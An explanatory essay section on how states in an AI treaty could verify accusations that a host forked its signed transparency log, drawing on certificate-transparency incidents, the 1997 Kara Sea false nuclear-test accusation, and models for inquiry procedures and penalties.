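B can also pressure A without withholding anything, by announcing that A has forked its log. The accusation is serious because a host that shows different histories to different states is probably hiding something, but it may be a lie or a mistake. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* forbids a log from signing inconsistent checkpoints, and defines two checkpoints as inconsistent if nobody can construct a consistency proof between them. Other states can use that definition to test most accusations within a day, if B shows them its evidence.

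### What B can show

| What B holds | What it establishes | What A owes in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of the same size with different roots, both signed by A | A's key signed both sides of a fork | An explanation |
| Two checkpoints of different sizes, both signed by A | Nothing yet | A consistency proof |
| A root, a screenshot or a report without A's signature | Nothing | Nothing |

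As explained earlier, two different signed roots for size 6 are enough to prove a contradiction. But the signatures don't show who used A's key or why.

If B instead holds R6 and N has a checkpoint at size 7, B has to ask A for a consistency proof. An honest A sends the hashes R4, h45 and h6. B hashes R4 with h45 and gets R6. It then hashes h45 with h6, hashes R4 with the result, and gets the root that N holds. If N's checkpoint came from the other side of a fork, A couldn't supply such a proof.

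Since the proof never exceeds about 2 kilobytes and reveals no entries, an honest host has little reason to refuse. The treaty could therefore make such requests routine and require A to answer within a day. If A doesn't answer, it has broken that rule, but it may have lost the data rather than forked the log.

Website certificate logs have produced real examples. In *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, Andrew Ayer (2020), who runs a monitoring service, reported that a log had signed one checkpoint at 228,935 entries and another, about two hours later, at 455,962. The log couldn't produce a valid proof that the second extended the first. Ayer had also downloaded the entries and calculated the root at the smaller size, which didn't match the root the log had signed.

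A similar suspicion in 2024 turned out to be wrong. In *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024* (2024), Bret McGee explained that the log had not given different roots for the same size. It was only serving old checkpoints, all with valid signatures. A's server could do the same after a fault. If it returned size 850 the day after B had seen size 900, B might think that A had erased 50 entries. A proof from 850 to 900 would show that it had not.

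### Why B can't invent a fork

In a transparency.dev story about designing a download service, users could fetch descriptions of the software, but the service didn't sign them. If two users found that their descriptions conflicted, the service could deny having written either. If it signed each description, it could not credibly deny writing them. Signing also protects the service, because nobody else can produce a description that appears to come from it.

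Hof and Carle apply the same reasoning to the arrangement described earlier, in which B records A's checkpoints in its own log. B can't frame A by inserting an invented checkpoint, because the checkpoint would lack A's signature. B also can't omit a genuine checkpoint unnoticed, because A holds B's signed promise to include it. If A and B collude, the arrangement provides no security.

The method also requires somebody to read all of B's log. If N finds R6 there, N knows that B received R6, but B's log might also contain R6\*. Hof and Carle have a monitor download every entry. B won't allow that for a log of its own AI research, so it would have to record other states' checkpoints in a separate log that anyone can read.

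*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) proves that a malicious monitor cannot frame an honest log for leaving out an entry the log had promised to include, unless the monitor forges the log's signature or finds two inputs with the same hash. The proof concerns missing entries, but a false charge of forking is no easier to fabricate, since B would have to forge A's signature on at least one checkpoint.

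B can make a false accusation without forging anything if A's engineers have been careless. In *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key* (2016), Ayer confirmed that a certificate company was signing a test log and its real log with the same key. The company could no longer prove that its real log was append-only, because anyone could present validly signed checkpoints from two different trees. A should use a separate key for testing and give the test log its own name, since the signature on a checkpoint covers the log's name.

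### Forks that nobody intended

A host can also fork its own log by accident. Suppose A signs R6, its storage fails, and its technicians restore a backup from size 4. The server then adds two new entries and signs a different root for size 6. B can prove that A signed both roots. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017) describes a certificate log that signed inconsistent checkpoints in connection with an outage of its cloud storage. The operator, Venafi, responded with a new recovery procedure and considered a design that depended less on that storage.

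A might also start two copies of the log software by mistake. Each would add different entries to the log at size 4 and sign the result. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024) describes a safeguard called compare-and-swap, which lets a copy replace the stored checkpoint only if it is still the one that copy started from. Once the first copy has replaced the size 4 checkpoint with one for size 6, the second copy can't replace it and has to stop.

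Compare-and-swap doesn't help if the technicians restore the stored checkpoint from the same old backup. But A can ask its witnesses for the log's size, since a witness that receives a request with the wrong old size replies with the size it last signed. A should query all seven before signing anything after a repair. If any of them reports 6 while A's backup ends at 4, A knows it has lost two entries and must not replace them with new ones. B might lie about the size, but it would have to show A's signature to support the claim.

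### One flipped bit

The certificate log Yeti2022 failed because of an even smaller fault. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) reports that his monitoring service raised an alarm on 30 June 2021 because the root it calculated from the log's first 65,569,149 entries differed from the root the log had signed. Ayer traced the problem to a single entry, and the operator then reported that one bit had changed before the log signed the root.

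To check this, Ayer took the correct hash of the entry and flipped each of its bits in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed root. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log. It would have had to either find an entry with the faulty hash, which is infeasible, or sign a second root for the same size, which would have forked the log. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

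Witnesses would not have noticed the fault in Yeti2022, because the log never had two histories. The faulty hash was part of the tree, and every consistency proof built on it would have been valid. Ayer found the fault because his service had all the entries. In A's private log, a similar fault might be found only when B challenged the affected record. With 3,200 random challenges and 65 million entries, the chance of picking that record is about 0.005%. The fault could go unnoticed for years and then be discovered during a crisis, when B would see a record that didn't match its hash and suspect that A had altered it.

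A can't easily fake this kind of fault, which leaves clearer evidence than most. If A changed an entry after logging it, about half of the 256 bits in the hash would change. To pass the change off as a flipped bit, A would need a false entry whose hash differed from the logged one by exactly one bit, and finding one would take about 2^248 attempts. The treaty could therefore safely accept any record whose hash is one bit off, even if A had flipped the bit on purpose, because A would still be tied to the original entry.

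### Stolen keys, real and pretended

If B steals A's signing key, B can produce a genuine conflicting pair without A's involvement. B could sign R6\* and claim to have found it, or send it to N before A's own checkpoint arrives. In the second case, N would sign R6\* in good faith and then have to reject R6.

A can also fork its log and blame someone who stole its signing key. In May 2020, attackers broke into a certificate log run by the company DigiCert through a flaw in its server-management software. In *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, Rowley (2020) wrote for DigiCert that the attackers did not seem to realise they could reach the signing key, but that the company had no proof they hadn't taken it and so decided to assume they had. DigiCert (2020) added that it didn't believe anyone had misused the key. An operator could excuse a deliberate fork by saying, as DigiCert did,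 that its key may have been stolen, and outsiders would find this hard to refute.

One way to tell the two apart is to look at which checkpoints A sent to each witness. A victim of theft has no reason to hide its real log, so it sends R6 to every witness. When N's server rejects R6, A learns that something is wrong and can report it. A host trying to deceive N has to withhold R6 from N, or N will see the conflict. N's server should therefore record every checkpoint A offers, including those it rejects.

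It also matters whether A ever opened an entry on the branch it disowns. A thief could write entries that A cannot open, because only the thief knows their contents. But if A has already opened the entry for Run 3 to N's inspectors, A can't later claim that a thief wrote it. Each witness would be wise to ask for a few entries to be opened from time to time, even if it can't rerun the work.

The treaty can also discourage false claims of key theft. Rowley advised users to distrust everything the log had issued after the last good checkpoint before the break-in. The treaty could similarly require a state that claims theft to replace its key, start a new log from the last checkpoint that all the witnesses accept, and open every later entry for inspection. A host that forked its log to hide a training run would gain little from claiming theft, because the claim would open the same period to inspection.

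Google's Chrome browser was more lenient about the cut-off. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) set it at the time the log stopped accepting entries. Another participant pointed out that this left about a day in which attackers may have had the key but Chrome would still count the log's receipts. O'Brien replied that an earlier date would break certificates and be unfair to the websites that had obtained them, without making Chrome's users any safer. Chrome can accept this risk because each certificate also needs a receipt from another log. In a treaty, the fork might have occurred during that day.

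### Secret evidence and honest contradictions

B may say it has proof of a fork but can't show it without exposing a spy. This excuse is weaker here than in most intelligence disputes. A satellite photograph may reveal how good the camera is, but a signed checkpoint reveals little about how B got it. The checkpoint is also equally convincing whoever hands it over, so B could give it to the secretariat anonymously.

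If only three officials in N ever had R6\*, A could still work out who leaked it. B could instead propose that all the witnesses publish their latest checkpoints at the same hour. If N's checkpoint conflicts with the others, the members will find the fork without learning that B already knew about it. Since B has these options, the members can reasonably disregard evidence of a fork that B refuses to show.

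A forking host can also turn its witnesses against each other. B has signed R6 and N has signed R6\*, so A's diplomats might tell B that N has been endorsing a false log. But neither witness has double-signed. Their signatures conflict because A gave them different checkpoints. B and N should always keep A's signature with their own, because otherwise A could claim that N had made up R6\*.

Knowing what each witness had seen when it signed would also help. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (Ford, 2019) describes a way for computers to agree on the order of events without relying on synchronised clocks. In its simplest form, each message includes a record of everything its sender has received so far. If witnesses exchanged such records, N could show that it had signed R6\* before it received R6 from anyone.

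### How often is a fork deliberate?

Suppose that in any year a host has a 1% chance of forking its log on purpose, a 2% chance of doing so by mistake, and a 1% chance that a thief does it with a stolen key. If each kind of fork is equally likely to come to light, the chance that a genuine conflicting pair is deliberate is

1 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 25%

If A and its seven witnesses all keep logs, the chance that at least one of them produces a conflicting pair in a given year is 28%. Over ten years, they could expect about three such pairs, most of them innocent. The share of deliberate forks among those discovered could be even lower, because members who fork a log deliberately try to hide it, while those who do so by accident usually don't. If only half of the deliberate forks were discovered, that share would fall from 25% to 14%.

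These figures are invented, and experience with certificates can't supply real ones. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) notes that Certificate Transparency still has no mechanism to verify that a log shows everybody the same history. Engineers have proposed "gossip" protocols, in which users compare what they have received, but nobody has standardised or deployed them. The known failures may mostly be accidents only because accidents are easier to find.

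More evidence can change the 25% considerably. Two findings would be especially useful:

| Finding | Chance if deliberate | Chance if an error | Chance if theft | Resulting chance of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The branches differ in substance, for example over whether a run took place | 95% | 2% | 50% | 64% |
| A also never offered N the checkpoint that it gave B | 95% | 10% | 5% | 97% |

The first finding counts against a restored backup, which may lose or reorder entries but is unlikely to replace "Run 3 starts" with "Maintenance starts, machines idle". A thief who wants to frame A might make that replacement, so the second finding is needed to make theft unlikely. The last figure assumes that the findings are independent once the cause is known, which is only roughly true.

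This is an example of what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If the members assume malice whenever they find a conflicting pair, they will be wrong three times out of four. If they accept every plea of malfunction, cheats have less to fear. Cankaya uses a rule from Aumann and Lindell that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the chance is 80%, the loss is 100 and the gain is 30. The expected loss is 80, so A is deterred. But if the members punish only one in four of the deliberate forks they find, the expected loss falls to 20, which is less than the gain, and A is no longer deterred.

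O'Brien explains that Chrome can't distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour, so it treats nearly every incident as intentional. A treaty could adopt part of this approach by attaching some consequences to any fork, whatever its cause. A would have to close the log, open the disputed entries and accept extra inspections, but would face sanctions only if the fork was found to be intentional.

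The automatic consequences have to be mild enough for an honest host to report its own mistakes. In the discussion that followed Rowley's announcement, Matt Palmer asked which other systems the same staff had worked on. Ryan Sleevi objected that people won't learn from failures if they fear being denounced for any mistake. Palmer said he wanted to find other systems with the same weakness. The secretariat could ask A Palmer's question without demanding the engineers' names.

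### The Kara Sea tremor

In August 1997, the United States accused Russia of apparently conducting a secret nuclear test. Satellite images had shown activity at Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya that one analyst called "a dead ringer" for test preparations, and seismometers recorded a tremor on 16 August. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), the first signal came from a station run by Russia's own defence ministry. About an hour after the tremor, computers at an international data centre near Washington used shared signals to locate it at sea, more than 60 miles from the test site.

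American intelligence analysts reached a different conclusion two days later. They discarded the data from the Russian and Swedish stations because they thought the sensors were poorly calibrated. They still believed the tremor was probably at sea, but thought it could have been at the test site. Their alert to policymakers left out this uncertainty and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

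van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, explain how discarding data made the error possible. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compression waves and slower shear waves, and each second between their arrivals adds about 8 kilometres to the distance. By coincidence, one Finnish station was almost exactly as far from the earthquake as from the test site. Its recording therefore had nearly the same interval as its recording of a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. A second Finnish station, at Kevo, was at different distances from the two places, and its data put the tremor at least 80 kilometres from the test site.

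The correction took much longer than the original analysis:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August | The data centre places the tremor at sea within about an hour |
| 18 August | The CIA issues its alert |
| 20 August | The United States formally complains to Russia |
| 21 August | Norwegian scientists tell the Pentagon that the tremor was offshore |
| 28 August | The accusation is in the newspapers |
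| Early September | A classified American report accepts that the tremor was at sea |
| 4 November | The CIA publicly says that it was almost certainly not nuclear |

The public correction came 80 days after the tremor. Even then, the CIA (1997) said experts couldn't be certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) notes that many respected seismologists had no such doubt. Russia had denied the charge and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya* reports that a Russian spokesman linked the press coverage to the US Senate's debate on ratifying the test-ban treaty.

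Norwegian, British and independent scientists were able to correct the charge because they could analyse the shared data themselves. But the data centre had no authority to settle the dispute. According to Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, the United States and other countries had insisted during the treaty negotiations that only governments should judge whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. Sykes also observes that senior officials found it difficult to call the allegation false once it had passed up the chain of command.

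A treaty on AI logs could give its secretariat more authority without asking it to make political judgments. The secretariat could check by arithmetic whether two checkpoints conflict and announce the result within an hour. Finding the cause would take longer, as it did in 1997, and unrelated activity could mislead investigators again. Russia had been carrying out weapons experiments at the test site then, which it said were permitted. If A's data centres were unusually busy in the week its log forked, B would probably connect the two.

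### An order of inquiry

The procedure that Cankaya wants rivals to agree on would disclose more at each step. Cankaya also wants them to test the system, to learn what its typical false alarms look like. For a suspected fork, the steps could be:

1. **Within an hour**, the secretariat checks the signatures, the log's name and the sizes. It dismisses any charge that lacks A's signature, and if the sizes differ it gives A 24 hours to supply a proof.
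2. **If there is a fork**, A stops using the key. All seven witnesses publish every checkpoint they hold since the last one they all signed.
3. **Within three days**, A gives the secretariat a written explanation, before it sees the witnesses' records of which checkpoints it offered them.
4. **Within two weeks**, A opens the entries on which the branches differ, in the isolated room described earlier. B compares them with the hashes from its taps.
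5. **If the cause is still unclear**, inspectors examine A's backups, server records and signing equipment.
6. **Within 60 days**, a panel that includes states from outside both alliances finds error, theft or intent, or reports that it can't tell.

The third step makes it harder for A to fit its story to the evidence. If A says it restored a backup on Tuesday but N received R6\* on Monday, the explanation fails. The fourth step comes before any inspection of A's computers because it reveals less and addresses the most useful question, which is how the two branches differ.

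Some inquiries won't reach a finding of error or malice, although Cankaya would like all of them to. A stolen key may leave no trace, and A may have lost the relevant records in the same accident that caused the fork. If the panel can't decide, the automatic consequences could last longer, with further inspections. That would give A a reason to preserve its records without treating a missing backup as proof of cheating.

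### Should a false accusation carry a penalty?

A penalty might discourage B from making accusations it knows are false, but it could also deter a state that has found a real fork from reporting it. No source found covers penalties for treaty accusations, so what follows is a simple model.

Suppose a state believes that a charge is true with probability *q*, and that it could prove a true charge with probability *s*. It gains *V* if it succeeds and pays a penalty *F* if it doesn't. It will speak up only if

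*qsV* > (1 − *qs*)*F*

Let B gain 5 from the headlines when it makes a charge that it knows is false. A penalty of 6 would deter it. The same penalty has these effects on honest accusers who have an even chance of proving a true charge:

| Honest accuser | Gain from success (*V*) | Belief that the charge is true (*q*) | Largest penalty it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, fairly sure | 10 | 80% | 6.7 |
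| B, unsure | 10 | 50% | 3.3 |
| N, fairly sure | 3 | 80% | 2.0 |

A penalty of 6 would therefore deter N from accusing A more readily than it would deter B, even though N's accusation would be more credible. N has less to gain from exposing A and may also depend on A for loans.

The problem does not arise when the accuser holds two conflicting checkpoints signed by A. The accuser can then prove the fork, so *q* and *s* are both 1 and no penalty will deter it. A request for a consistency proof is not an accusation and should never carry a penalty. The members lose nothing by dismissing an accusation made without two conflicting signed checkpoints, though news coverage of it may still harm A.

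A penalty could also make mistaken accusers less willing to withdraw their accusations. The American government was slow to correct its charge against Russia even though it faced no formal punishment for being wrong. A fine for admitting the mistake would have given its officials another reason to call the evidence ambiguous.

Punishing fabrication, such as altering a proof or using a stolen key, would be safer than punishing every failed charge. The rules could also require a state that publicly accuses another of forking its log to submit its evidence to the secretariat within 24 hours or withdraw the charge. If it withdrew promptly, it would face no penalty, but the secretariat would announce the withdrawal as prominently as the accuser had announced the charge.
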